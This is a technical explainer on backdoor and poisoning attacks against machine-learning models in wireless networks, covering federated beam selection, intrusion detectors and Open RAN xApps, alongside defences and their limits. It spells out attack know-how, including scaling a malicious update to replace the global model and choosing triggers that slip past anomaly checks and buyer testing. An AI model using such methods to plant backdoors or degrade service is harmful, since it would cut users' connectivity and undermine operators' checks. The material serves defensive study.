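Millimetre-wave radio uses frequencies of roughly 30 to 300 GHz, where signals fade quickly. A base station compensates by combining many small antennas into a narrow beam, which it has to point at the user. Trying every beam will find the right one, but it adds delay and uses up capacity, as Pacheco, Braun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dynamic Adaptive Federated Learning for mmWave Sector Selection*. If the base station has 64 beams and the receiver has 16, for example, a full search covers 1,024 pairs, and a moving car soon needs another search.

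A model can shorten the search. *A Survey of Beam Management for mmWave and THz Communications Towards 6G* (2023) describes neural networks that predict the best beam from the user's location, a laser scan of the surroundings (LIDAR), or measurements of a lower-frequency channel. Such a network can give each beam pair a probability, so that the base station tests only the most likely few, making for example 5 measurements instead of 1,024.

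### Training without collecting the data

These models need many examples, and according to the survey, developers must keep collecting new ones as the surroundings change. Cars could supply them while driving, but their scans are large and reveal where the cars have been. In *Federated mmWave beam selection utilizing LIDAR data*, Mashhadi and colleagues (2021) proposed that connected vehicles use federated learning to train a shared network on their own scans.

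In each round, a server sends the current global model to some of the devices. Each device trains a copy on its own data and returns the result, and the server averages the changes. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *SADBA*, write the rule as:

$$G^{t+1}=G^{t}+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(L_i^{t+1}-G^{t}\big)$$

*G* is the global model's parameters, *L*ᵢ is the model that device *i* returns, *m* is the number of devices in the round, *n* is the total number of devices, and η controls the size of the server's step. The difference *L*ᵢ − *G* is device *i*'s update. The server never receives the scans, so it can't search them for poisoned examples.

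Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022) applied backdoors to this setting in *Backdoor Federated Learning-Based mmWave Beam Selection*. As a made-up example, suppose the trigger is a box of a certain size at a certain height above the road. A compromised car adds the box to some of its scans and changes their label from beam 12, the best one, to beam 40, which points down another street. Once the backdoor is in the shared model, the attacker could park a trailer carrying such a box at the roadside, and passing cars might lose their connection even though no one had tampered with them.

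A base station that tests the five most likely beams would be harder to mislead, because the attacker would have to push every usable beam out of the top five. A backdoor that changes only the first choice would do little harm to such a station, so the attack success rate for a single predicted beam could overstate the damage.

### How one device can outweigh 99 others

Averaging reduces the effect of a lone attacker's update. Suppose 100 devices take part and η is 1. One parameter is 0.50 in the global model and 0.90 in the attacker's backdoored model. The other 99 devices have nearly finished learning and send updates of 0.001 each. If the attacker sends the difference of 0.40 without scaling it up, the new value is 0.50 + (0.099 + 0.40) / 100 = 0.505, still far below 0.90.

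The attacker can cancel the division by 100 by multiplying the update by 100 before sending it:

$$0.50+\frac{0.099+100\times 0.40}{100}=0.901$$

The parameter in the global model now almost exactly equals the attacker's. The same happens to every parameter at once, so one device has replaced the global model with its own. In general, the attacker must scale its update by *n*/η, and the method works best late in training, when the honest updates are small or cancel out. Feng and colleagues credit this method, called model replacement, to Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2020). In one image-classification task, they report, an attacker with 1% of the participants succeeded as often by scaling its updates as one with 20% did by poisoning data alone.

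The server can counter this by limiting the length of each update. If *u* is the update and *C* the limit, the server uses:

$$u'=u\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\lVert u\rVert}\right)$$

Clipping shortens any update longer than a limit *C* without changing its direction. In the one-parameter example, a limit of 0.05 shrinks the attacker's update from 40 to 0.05, so it moves the average by 0.0005. The attacker would need 800 rounds to move the parameter by 0.40, even if no honest device pulled it back. If *f* of the *n* devices are attackers, they can shift the average by at most *fC*/*n* per round.

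Clipping removes the advantage of scaling up a malicious update, but it doesn't detect backdoors. A malicious update that is no larger than an honest one passes through unchanged, and the attacker can keep submitting such updates in later rounds.

### Defences before, during and after merging

Wan and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act. Before merging updates, the server can reject or scale down suspicious ones. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes Krum as adding up each update's distances to the others and keeping only the update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum keeps several. In FLTrust, the server trains its own model on a small set of trusted data and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to its own.

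When merging, the server can replace the average with a statistic that extreme values affect less. Suppose five devices send 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 40 for one parameter. The average is 8.016 and the median is 0.02. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values gives 0.023.

*PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these rules on an intrusion detector that ten simulated oilfield sites trained together. The detector sorted flows of industrial network traffic into normal traffic and 14 kinds of attack. Two malicious sites altered three features in half of their attack flows and relabelled those flows as normal. The researchers chose the three features that were least informative about the type of traffic. They trained the detector for 30 rounds and repeated each test ten times.

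With ordinary averaging, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time. The table shows results for the other rules against a plain backdoor update and one multiplied by three. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over all 15 classes.

| Server's rule | Macro-F1 without an attack | Success, plain backdoor | Success, tripled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject by length | 0.706 | 100% | 90.1% |
| Reject by length and direction | 0.708 | 100% | 87.2% |
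| The same, with clipping | 0.697 | 99.3% | 4.8% |
| The same, with clipping, noise and limits on the merged update | 0.680 | 15.0% | 0.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 40.1% | 0.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 5.4% | 5.6% |

The plain backdoor was harder to stop than the tripled one under most rules. Aljumaily and colleagues explain that the plain updates were small and pointed in much the same direction as the trusted reference, so they passed the tests for length and direction. Multi-Krum's 40.1% is an average over ten runs. The backdoor always worked in some runs and almost never in the others, so an operator who trained once wouldn't know which case applied.

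The server's rejection rule was probably a large part of why the tripled backdoor disappeared, though the researchers credit clipping. Clipping can't be the whole explanation, because a tripled update points in the same direction as a plain one and is at least as long after clipping, so it should do at least as much harm. The rejection rule discarded any update longer than 3.5 times the reference. In an early clean run, honest updates had a median length of 1.22 times the reference, and three times that is 3.66. If backdoor updates had similar lengths, the server would have rejected many of the tripled ones, and clipping would have removed the extra weight of the rest.

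The trimmed mean did best against the plain backdoor, perhaps because of the chosen trigger. Training at honest sites should barely change the weights attached to the trigger's three uninformative features, so the attackers' changes would stand out. The trimmed mean dropped the three highest and three lowest of the ten values for each parameter, enough to discard both attackers' values. A trigger in features that honest sites also rely on might be harder to remove this way.

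A defender can try to repair the model after merging. In a 2023 companion study on beam selection, a backdoor survived fine-tuning in a new environment, much as the backdoors in fingerprinting encoders did. The researchers then used machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model forget something specific. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), they combined adversarial unlearning with label smoothing.

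Adversarial unlearning usually alternates between searching for an input change that causes many wrong predictions, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger, and training the model to predict correctly despite that change. It depends on finding a change that resembles the trigger, and Neural Cleanse's failure against the amplifier trigger shows that such searches can fail. Fine-tuning on clean data includes no such search. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct beam from 100% to, say, 90% and shares the remaining 10% among the other beams, which discourages the model from assigning a probability close to 100% to any one beam.

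### Honest devices with unusual data

Most of these rules assume that honest updates resemble one another, but in beam selection they often don't. Suppose nine cars drive along a main road while a van delivers parcels in a side street. The cars' updates improve beam selection along the main road, while the van's update changes the parameters for beams that the cars never use. The van's update therefore looks like an attacker's when updates are compared by distance or direction. If the server excludes it, the model won't learn which beams to use in the side street.

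Aljumaily and colleagues measured this effect without any attackers present. Multi-Krum accepted 93.5% of updates from the third of sites with the most typical traffic, but only 40.7% from the least typical third. A length limit of 1.5 times the reference rejected 43.5% of honest updates, again mostly from unusual sites. Raising the limit to 3.5 times the reference reduced the rejection rate to 0.9%, but at that limit most of the tripled backdoors succeeded when the server didn't clip.

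Excluding unusual sites harms training because they hold examples that the other sites lack. A detector trained at one site alone caught 73% of man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an intruder secretly relays traffic between two machines. The jointly trained detector caught all of them.

The differences also help the attacker, because if honest updates vary widely, the server needs a loose threshold, which can let a malicious update through. Wan and colleagues add that a compromised device may overhear other devices' updates and design its own to resemble them, a risk specific to radio.

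### When the server cannot see individual updates

Encrypting the radio link to the server prevents this eavesdropping and still lets the server inspect each update. Some systems hide the updates from the server too, because updates reveal something about the data behind them. Aljumaily and colleagues could estimate which kinds of traffic each site had from unprotected updates, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the estimates and the true values. An operator might not want anyone to know which attacks its sites experience.

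Secure aggregation hides individual updates but gives the server their sum. Suppose three devices have updates of 2, 3 and 400, and agree on random masks of 150, −420 and 270, which add up to zero. They send 152, −417 and 670. The server adds these and gets 405, the correct total, but it can't tell that one device contributed 400. It also can't compute the median, drop the extremes or measure distances between updates, so none of the rules in the table work without additional mechanisms.

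*A Survey of Beam Management for mmWave and THz Communications Towards 6G* describes over-the-air computation, in which devices transmit their updates at the same time and the radio waves add together on the way. This saves capacity, but a server that receives only the combined wave cannot check individual updates, even if they are not encrypted.

Aljumaily and colleagues designed their system to restore some of the lost checks. Each site splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each of two servers. The servers jointly compute the update's length and direction, and learn only whether it passes. These checks stopped cruder sabotage, such as reversing updates and multiplying them by four, but the plain backdoor still succeeded 100% of the time. Adding noise and further limits reduced its success rate to 15%, compared with 5.4% for the trimmed mean, which requires access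 to every update. The system also needed about 19 times as much communication as ordinary averaging, and the updates are no longer private if the two servers share what they receive.

### The size of the trigger

The 5.4% figure comes from one trigger on one dataset. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, examined how far such results depend on the attack and on how researchers test defences. Ten clients trained an intrusion detector on data of uneven composition, and two were malicious in the main tests. The attackers added a fixed amount to several features of their flows so that the detector would label the flows benign. Tusar and Sazid ran each test with six random seeds and kept the server's trusted data separate from the clients' data.

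The researchers compared plain averaging, FLTrust and their own defence, RepGuard. RepGuard scores each client by running its model on the server's trusted data and comparing its internal features, outputs and accuracy with those of a trusted model. It then merges only the highest-scoring clients' updates and pulls the result towards the trusted model's update.

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, how well each defence worked depended on the size of the trigger. The researchers rescaled each feature by its standard deviation, so a size of 1 apparently means one standard deviation. At a size of 0.5, the backdoor succeeded 40% of the time with plain averaging, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. At sizes of 2 and above, it almost always succeeded, whatever the defence. In the harshest test, with a size of 5, the macro-F1 score was 0.30 with plain averaging and 0.68 with RepGuard, but the backdoor still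 succeeded 97% of the time against RepGuard.

A defence can therefore restore a detector's ordinary performance while leaving the backdoor in place. An operator who saw the F1 score recover would probably conclude that the defence had worked.

Tusar and Sazid also gave the server the exact trigger so it could test each client's model for the backdoor. In a test with triggers of size 1, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 49% to 12%. They argue that earlier studies of such defences reported success rates near zero because the defender was given the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. Differential privacy, which limits each example's influence on training and adds noise, didn't help much. Even at the strongest privacy setting, the backdoor succeeded 73% of the time.

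RepGuard did best when the clients' data differed most, with an attack success rate of 48% compared with 86% for FLTrust. When the clients' data were nearly alike, the rates were 94% and 98%. This seems to contradict the idea that varied data protects the attacker, but the results differed greatly between seeds and the trend wasn't steady, so they are weak evidence either way.

These results also depend on the dataset. On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, where 96% of flows are benign, the defences reduced the success of a size-5 trigger from 99.9% to between 40% and 59%. Tusar and Sazid changed the feature table, not the packets, so an attacker might be unable to produce traffic with such large shifts. They also report no success rate for a detector trained without attackers. A shift of five standard deviations could make some attacks look benign even to that detector, in which case part of the 97% would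 be evasion rather than the backdoor's effect.

### How many devices the attacker needs

In a distributed backdoor attack, an attacker with several devices trains each on one piece of the trigger, then presents the whole trigger to the merged model. Earlier research found this more effective than a single attacker with the full trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, point out that these comparisons changed the number of attackers as well as the trigger. They separated the two factors in 875 training runs on image classifiers.

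Adding attackers who all used the full trigger raised the success rate by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. Most of the advantage therefore came from the extra devices. In models trained on pieces of the trigger, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. A defender who tests only the full trigger would miss these partial triggers.

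In a wireless network, extra participants may be cheap. Zhang, Fang and colleagues studied base stations that jointly train a model to predict mobile traffic, and argue that an attacker would find it easier to set up fake base stations than to compromise real ones. Each fake station sends the server the model:

$$\theta_i=\eta\,\hat\theta+(1-\eta)\,\theta^{t}$$

Here θᵗ is the current global model, θ̂ is a poor model towards which the attacker wants to pull it, and η is a scaling factor, separate from the server's step size above. If a parameter is now 0.5, the poor model has 0.1 and η is 10, the station sends 10 × 0.1 − 9 × 0.5 = −3.5. This overshoots 0.1 so that the update still has an effect after averaging, as in model replacement. The attack has no trigger and makes all predictions worse, so it is sabotage and not a backdoor. But fake stations could also submit backdoored updates, and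 a trimmed mean set up for three attackers offers little protection against thirty.

Federated learning without a central server is also vulnerable to backdoors. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025) simulated vehicles that average their models directly with their neighbours'. The vehicles learned to recognise senders that flood the network with messages, and 94 of them had data. The trigger was a reported position of (0, 0), a real point on the simulated map. The attacker had to poison 70 vehicles to reach a 90% success rate averaged over all vehicles, and poisoning 10 barely achieved 20%. When a vehicle trained alone, poisoning about a tenth of its data gave a 94% success rate.

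Demir and colleagues conclude that joint training makes the vehicles more resilient, because the attacker needs to poison 70 vehicles instead of one. But that compares fooling the whole network with fooling a single vehicle. If ten poisoned vehicles had trained alone, the trigger would have worked on roughly those ten and almost no others, for an average success rate of about 11% across the network. With joint training, the average was about 20%. Unless the shared model already missed many triggered messages before the poisoning, sharing weakened the backdoor in each poisoned vehicle but spread it to unpoisoned ones. The attackers only altered data and didn't scale their updates, which could have reduced the number of vehicles they needed.

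## An Open RAN control application that cuts one group's capacity

A mobile base station divides its radio capacity into resource blocks, small units of frequency and time, and shares them among its users. In Open RAN, a machine-learning control application called an xApp can decide how many blocks each group of users receives. In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in such an application. When the trigger was present, the xApp usually gave one group 3 blocks instead of about 30.

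Most of the models in the previous sections learned from examples labeled with the correct answer. This xApp learns from rewards and has no labels to falsify, so the attacker corrupts the rewards.

### The controller and its xApps

Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* that in a traditional radio access network, one vendor defined the interfaces between the parts and tailored the software to its own equipment. Five operators, including AT&T, China Mobile and Deutsche Telekom, founded the O-RAN Alliance in 2018 to change this. Its specifications split the base station into units that different vendors can supply and add software controllers that manage those units.

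*ColO-RAN* (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2021) describes two controllers. The near-real-time controller runs the xApps and can manage hundreds of base station units. The slower controller works on timescales above a second, collects training data and keeps a catalogue of finished xApps. A developer gathers data from the network, designs a model, trains and tests it, and packages it as an xApp. The operator then installs it from the catalogue.

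The base station sends KPIs to the near-real-time controller over an interface called E2. The xApp feeds them to its model and uses the same interface to send back a command, such as a new allocation of resource blocks. The next KPIs reflect that command, and the cycle repeats.

The allocation divides capacity among slices, which are shares of one physical network set aside for different kinds of traffic. Polese and colleagues used one slice for video and other heavy traffic, one for sensors, and one for messages that must arrive with little delay. In their dataset, each video user received a steady 4 megabits per second, while sensor users averaged 30 kilobits per second and low-delay users averaged 10. All three slices shared 50 resource blocks.

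### Learning from rewards

*ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning has become the preferred form of machine learning in Open RAN because it can adapt to changing traffic and interference. At each step the learner, called an agent, observes a state, chooses an action and then receives a reward. Here the state is a set of KPIs and the action is an allocation of blocks.

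Lacava and colleagues based the reward on the ratio of blocks granted to blocks requested. If video users request 30 blocks, granting 24 gives a ratio of 0.8 and granting 3 gives 0.1. Nobody tells the agent which allocation is correct. It tries allocations and gradually favours those that lead to a high return, the total of present and future rewards:

$$G_t = r_t+\gamma\, r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

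Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to make the target action look like the agent's best choice whenever the trigger is present. Raising the reward for that one step may not be enough, because the agent also takes later rewards into account.

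### Fixed and adjusted rewards

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) presented the first backdoors in agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. During training, the attack adds a trigger to a small share of the states. In those states, it sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the attacker's target action and to −1 otherwise.

Kiourti and colleagues tested the attack on Atari video games, using a 3-by-3-pixel patch as the trigger. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, made agents choose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. In the game Breakout, an ordinary agent survived an average of 723 consecutive states with the patch before losing a life, while agents with a targeted backdoor survived about 25. Activation clustering failed to find the poisoned states, which the researchers attribute partly to there being so few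 of them.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that fixed rewards cannot work in every environment. As a simplified example, suppose the trigger is present and the target action leads to no later rewards, while another action leads to later rewards worth 3 after discounting. With fixed rewards of +1 and −1, the return is 1 for the target action and −1 + 3 = 2 for the other, so the agent learns to take the other action despite the penalty.

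SleeperNets avoids this by waiting until the end of an episode, a complete run of steps, before it changes anything. By then the attacker knows which rewards followed each step and can subtract them. The new reward for a triggered step is:

$$r'_t=\pm c-\alpha\gamma\,\hat V_{t+1}$$

The first term is +*c* for the target action and −*c* for any other. V̂ is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, and α sets how much of it to subtract. In the example, with *c* and α both equal to 1, the other action has a return of −1 − 3 + 3 = −1, and the target action keeps its return of 1. SleeperNets also adjusts the reward of the preceding step so the poisoning does not distort what the agent learns about untriggered states.

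Rathbun and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the best policy for an agent trained on these rewards always takes the target action when the trigger is present and otherwise performs as well as an unpoisoned agent. SleeperNets reached an attack success rate of 100% in six test environments, including simulated driving and Bitcoin trading. The rate for a version of TrojDRL that didn't alter the agent's actions ranged from 57% to 99.8%.

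Rathbun and colleagues say the attack's main limitation is that the adjusted rewards can become very large, so a victim who checks the rewards for outliers may notice them. The victim can make this check only if they can see the training.

### Poisoning the xApp

In the scenario that Lacava and colleagues tested, an operator obtains a finished xApp from an outside supplier that controlled all of its training. The supplier wants to harm a competitor's customers, whose traffic runs in the video slice. The target action is an allocation of 3 blocks, the smallest in the data.

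The researchers trained their agent on the public dataset that Polese and colleagues recorded with 7 base stations and 42 users. The dataset covers 73 hours of operation and has 35,512,393 records after cleaning. The agent could choose among 21 allocations. Its neural network was small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

They compared two triggers. The first sets the number of connected users to 19 and the power headroom, which is the transmission power a device has in reserve, to 15. Both values look plausible because they fall within the ranges in the data, where the number of users runs from 1 to 20 and the headroom is either 0 or 31. The second trigger sets the amount of waiting data, the throughput and the number of packets to the impossible values −1, −2 and −3.

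The poisoning budget caps the poisoning rate, which is the share of training observations that the attacker poisons. The table gives attack success rates averaged over several sizes of reward change.

| Poisoning budget | TrojDRL, plausible trigger | TrojDRL, impossible trigger | SleeperNets, plausible trigger | SleeperNets, impossible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
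| 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| 25% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

An agent that picked at random among 21 allocations would choose the target 4.8% of the time. TrojDRL's rates are far below that, so it apparently planted no backdoor. The agents had learned that 3 blocks is a bad allocation and avoided it, with or without the trigger. The same applies to SleeperNets at budgets of 0.5% and 25%.

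Lacava and colleagues report no success rate for an unpoisoned agent, but the TrojDRL results partly make up for this. If the trigger values alone pushed agents towards small allocations, the TrojDRL agents would have chosen them too. The backdoor therefore very probably caused the 90% success rate.

The two triggers performed equally well, so an attacker can use plausible values without weakening the attack. Rejecting impossible measurements, such as a negative throughput, would stop the second trigger but not the first.

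### Why TrojDRL failed

Lacava and colleagues attribute TrojDRL's failure to its fixed rewards, which cannot adapt to different states, and note that Open RAN is harder to attack than simpler environments with fewer actions. The size of the reward changes may also have contributed. In the Atari games, Kiourti and colleagues used +1 and −1, the largest values their normalised rewards allowed. The Open RAN tests used base values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, but SleeperNets could change rewards by much more because it also subtracts later rewards. Its changes averaged about 15 in one configuration.

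The Open RAN comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the size of the reward changes. Rathbun and colleagues separated them in a driving simulation by setting α to 0, so that both attacks changed rewards by similar amounts. SleeperNets still did better, with a success rate above 95% at a budget of 0.25%, while TrojDRL reached 57% at 0.5%.

### The collapse at 25%

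The collapse at 25% is unexpected, because a larger poisoning budget should normally strengthen a backdoor. Lacava and colleagues say the cause is hard to determine and offer two possible explanations.

The first possible explanation is that the agent learned to ignore the altered KPIs because, with a quarter of the observations poisoned, their values no longer matched the rewards consistently. This is hard to reconcile with the attack's success at 10% poisoning. The attack rewards the same action in every triggered state, so more examples should make that pattern easier to learn.

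The other explanation is that the poisoning overwhelmed the training. Early on, the altered rewards may have dominated the agent's returns, so it chose 3 blocks whether or not the trigger was present. The poisoning then stopped because SleeperNets pauses it once the attack's success rate reaches 100%. An xApp that always starved the video slice would fail ordinary tests, so no operator would install it.

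However, an agent that always chose 3 blocks would also choose them when the trigger was present, so the attack's measured success rate would be close to 100%, not 1%. The explanation works only if the agent later stopped always choosing 3 blocks. Ordinary rewards could have taught it to avoid the small allocation again while the attack was paused, and training may have ended before the attack took effect again. A record of the success rate during training would show whether this happened, but Lacava and colleagues give only final figures.

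The budget is hard to convert into a number of poisoned observations because Lacava and colleagues don't state how many observations the agent saw. They stopped training at 150,000, but call these epochs in one place and episodes in another. A 1% budget therefore may not mean 355,000 records, which is 1% of the dataset.

A supplier who controls the training has little reason to keep the poisoning budget low, since nobody else sees the training data. Such an attacker is limited instead by the need for the xApp to perform well on clean measurements. Lacava and colleagues don't compare that performance with an honestly trained agent's, so it is unclear how much the successful backdoors reduce it. Rathbun and colleagues made this comparison in their six environments, where agents poisoned by SleeperNets kept at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's return.

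Lacava and colleagues also simplified the xApp by removing its autoencoder, so that they could see how each poisoned value affected the agent. The original design by Polese and colleagues passes the KPIs through the autoencoder to make the agent more robust to imperfect measurements. The 90% figure may not apply to that design, because an autoencoder made backdoors much harder to plant in Severi and colleagues' intrusion detectors.

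### A trigger that ordinary tests never contain

The plausible trigger combines 19 users with a power headroom of 15, and neither value appears in the dataset. Some records have 18 users and others have 20, while power headroom is always 0 or 31. A buyer could therefore test the xApp on all 35.5 million records without activating the backdoor.

This is deliberate, because Rathbun and colleagues' proof assumes that triggered states never occur in normal operation. If they did, the agent would receive ordinary rewards in some triggered states and altered rewards in others, and the two would conflict. In practice, the attack also works with rare triggers, but it works best with values that never occur.

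The same property makes the trigger easy to detect. Before installing the xApp, the operator could list every value each KPI takes in trusted data, then raise an alarm when a new one appears. Both 19 and 15 would raise this alarm. Lacava and colleagues chose values within the normal range so that anomaly detectors might overlook them, which would work against a detector that checks only the minimum and maximum.

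Such a check would also produce false alarms. A nineteenth user will eventually connect to a busy base station, and real devices probably report power headrooms between 0 and 31. The check works best for KPIs with few possible values. Throughput varies almost continuously, so new values appear all the time. An attacker could also choose values that are common separately but never occur together, such as a high throughput with very few packets. The operator would then have to check combinations of KPIs. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that uses the usual relations between KPIs to remove unusual patterns before the xApp receives them.

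### Two places where the trigger can enter

The attacker also needs a way to put the trigger into the KPIs once the xApp is running. Lacava and colleagues consider two places to do this, one of which is the E2 interface, where the attacker alters measurements on their way from the base station to the controller.

The other is the shared data layer, a database inside the controller from which several xApps read their measurements. An attacker with access to the controller, or another malicious xApp, can take genuine KPIs, add the trigger and write them back. The attacker can also alter the values as an xApp retrieves them.

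Both routes require breaching the network's own systems. Lacava and colleagues cite earlier work in which missing authentication between base stations, controllers and xApps allowed attackers to tamper with data. Open RAN's security standards are meant to close this gap. Trend Micro's *Open RAN* describes two flaws in a widely available reference version of the controller software, one in access control and one in message handling. A rogue xApp could exploit them to attack other parts of the system.

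An intruder with this much access may not need a backdoor. The E2 interface carries commands as well as KPIs, so someone who can rewrite its messages might order the base station to give the video slice 3 blocks. The backdoor would be more useful to an attacker who can alter measurements but not commands. It also hides the cause. The approved xApp issues the harmful command itself, so an investigator who checks for forged commands will find none.

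An outsider can influence one KPI, the number of users, by connecting devices. Lacava and colleagues don't test whether an attacker could activate the backdoor this way, without a breach.

### The live test

Lacava and colleagues then installed a backdoored xApp on a working Open RAN controller in Colosseum, a laboratory system with 256 software-controlled radios. Experimenters can use half of the radios, while the rest work with specialised processors to reproduce the fading and echoes of a chosen environment. The experimenters' radios send real waveforms through this emulated channel instead of the air.

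The test had one base station and one user in the video slice, who downloaded data as fast as the connection allowed. The xApp came from a SleeperNets run with a budget of 10% and the plausible trigger. At first it adjusted the allocation to the user's demand and granted about 30 blocks on average. The researchers activated the trigger after about 21 seconds. The allocation then fell to 3 blocks, and throughput dropped by an average of 87%.

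The allocation sometimes jumped back up because the backdoor worked only about 91% of the time. That success rate roughly accounts for the loss of throughput. If throughput is proportional to the number of blocks, a constant allocation of 3 blocks instead of 30 would reduce throughput by 90%. If the other 9% of decisions restored all 30 blocks, the average would be 0.91 × 3 + 0.09 × 30 = 5.4 blocks, a reduction of 82%.

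The amount of data waiting at the base station also fell, by about half. The download used TCP, a protocol that slows the sender when the connection becomes congested, so a queue need not build up when capacity drops. An operator who monitored only the queue could conclude that the user wanted less data. Comparing throughput with the number of blocks the xApp granted would point more directly to the cause.

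Lacava and colleagues report an 87% degradation of network performance, but the figure is one user's loss in one slice. The test doesn't show what happens when many users compete, or whether customers in the other slices would benefit from the freed blocks. It does show that the backdoor works in a running controller as well as on stored records.

Only one user was connected, so a report of 19 users was false. The base station has a count of the devices it serves, so a controller could fetch that count by a second route and compare it with the report. This check would catch a trigger added on the way to the xApp, but not one that an attacker creates by connecting real devices.

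### Who could plant the backdoor

An attacker's most direct way to get a backdoored xApp into a network is through an application marketplace. Lacava and colleagues expect operators to buy many xApps from outside suppliers. Uddin and colleagues describe a growing market in pretrained xApps because individual operators cannot sustain the training costs. They add that such an xApp may arrive as a sealed program whose parameters the operator cannot inspect or retrain.

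Even an honest supplier's xApp could acquire a backdoor later. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attack that directly alters a trained agent's parameters and needs no training data. Someone who gained access to the catalogue could replace a clean xApp with a modified one. Comparing the file's hash with the supplier's would reveal the replacement, as with the fingerprinting encoders.

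Lacava and colleagues think an attacker who can alter the data but not the model or its training is unlikely in Open RAN. The specifications require developers to train models offline, on stored data, before installing them. They allow training on the live network only to fine-tune a pretrained model, so an attacker has little opportunity to feed false measurements to an agent while it learns. Lacava and colleagues therefore left this weaker attacker for future work and tested only the outsourced trainer.

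Offline training blocks that route but allows another, because the stored data may come from someone else. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors by altering a stored dataset, without access to the training process. They first trained an agent on the dataset to minimize its reward, which showed them the worst action in each state. They then added a trigger to some of the states, paired each of these with its worst action and recorded a high reward.

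Gong and colleagues tested nine offline learning algorithms on three robot-control tasks and one driving task. All nine were vulnerable when 10% of the data was altered. Performance fell by an average of 3.4% without the trigger, and by between 47% and 65%, depending on the task, when the trigger was present 5% of the time. Fine-tuning on clean data barely helped.

These results weaken the argument that offline training makes a data-only attacker unlikely. Lacava and colleagues trained on a public dataset that several other studies have used, and they mention a poisoned open dataset as one way to plant a backdoor. The reward depends on the numbers of blocks requested and granted, which are stored in the records, so someone who altered the records could also alter the reward. It isn't known whether this would work on an xApp, because Gong and colleagues didn't test network control and SleeperNets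 relies on changing rewards during training.

A simulator can also supply poisoned experience. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) presents an attack in which a malicious simulator plants a backdoor without reading or changing the agent's rewards. Developers who train xApps in someone else's simulator would need to trust it as much as they trust a dataset.

### Searching for the trigger in a simulator

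An operator can use a trustworthy simulator to test an xApp before installing it. Chen and colleagues developed a method that needs no access to the xApp's parameters. The method treats the search for a trigger as a game in which the tester tries to make the xApp fail.

The tester builds a tree of possible moves, such as what a malicious user might do at each step. At each point in the tree, it tries either a random move or one similar to the most damaging move so far, then simulates the xApp's response and measures the lost reward. It passes the highest loss back up the tree so that later attempts concentrate on the most promising branches. Finally, it replays the most damaging sequences to confirm that they reliably cause a failure.

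Chen and colleagues tested the method on backdoored agents that controlled connections and power in a simulated mobile network. They compared it with PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a second agent to find triggers. Each search ran for up to 1,000 episodes, and the table shows the share of searches that found a trigger.

| How readily the backdoor responds to its trigger | Chen and colleagues' method | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
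|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Sometimes | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Rarely | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The method reported no triggers in clean agents. It worked less well when users were close to the base station, because their strong connections masked the backdoor's effect. A backdoor that rarely responds is harder to find but less useful to an attacker, so the first row is the closest match for the xApp in the live test, where the earlier method did just as well.

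To find the trigger of 19 users and a headroom of 15, a tester would have to search over KPI values instead of users' behaviour. If the number of users runs from 1 to 20 and the headroom from 0 to 31, these two KPIs have only 20 × 32 = 640 combinations, and the tester could try them all under various traffic conditions. But the tester doesn't know which KPIs the attacker chose. The dataset has 20 KPIs, which form 190 pairs, and some KPIs have many possible values. The amount of waiting data, for example, ranges from 0 to 184,665 bytes.

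Once the method has found a trigger, it can also protect a running xApp. When a user's behaviour resembles a known trigger, the defence simulates 50 alternative responses and replaces the xApp's choice with the best one. In the simulated network, this restored at least 95% of the data rate that a clean agent achieved. Each replacement took about 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer. This is too slow for an xApp on the shortest cycle, 10 milliseconds, but fast enough for one that receives new KPIs every quarter of a second. The dataset that Lacava and colleagues used has that quarter-second interval.

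## Filtering triggers out of an Open RAN application's measurements

An operator that buys an xApp as a sealed program can't search the training data for poisoned samples, prune the model or fine-tune it. It can still record how its own network normally behaves and change what the xApp receives. Uddin and colleagues do both in ORAN-DEFEND, which filters the KPIs before they reach the xApp.

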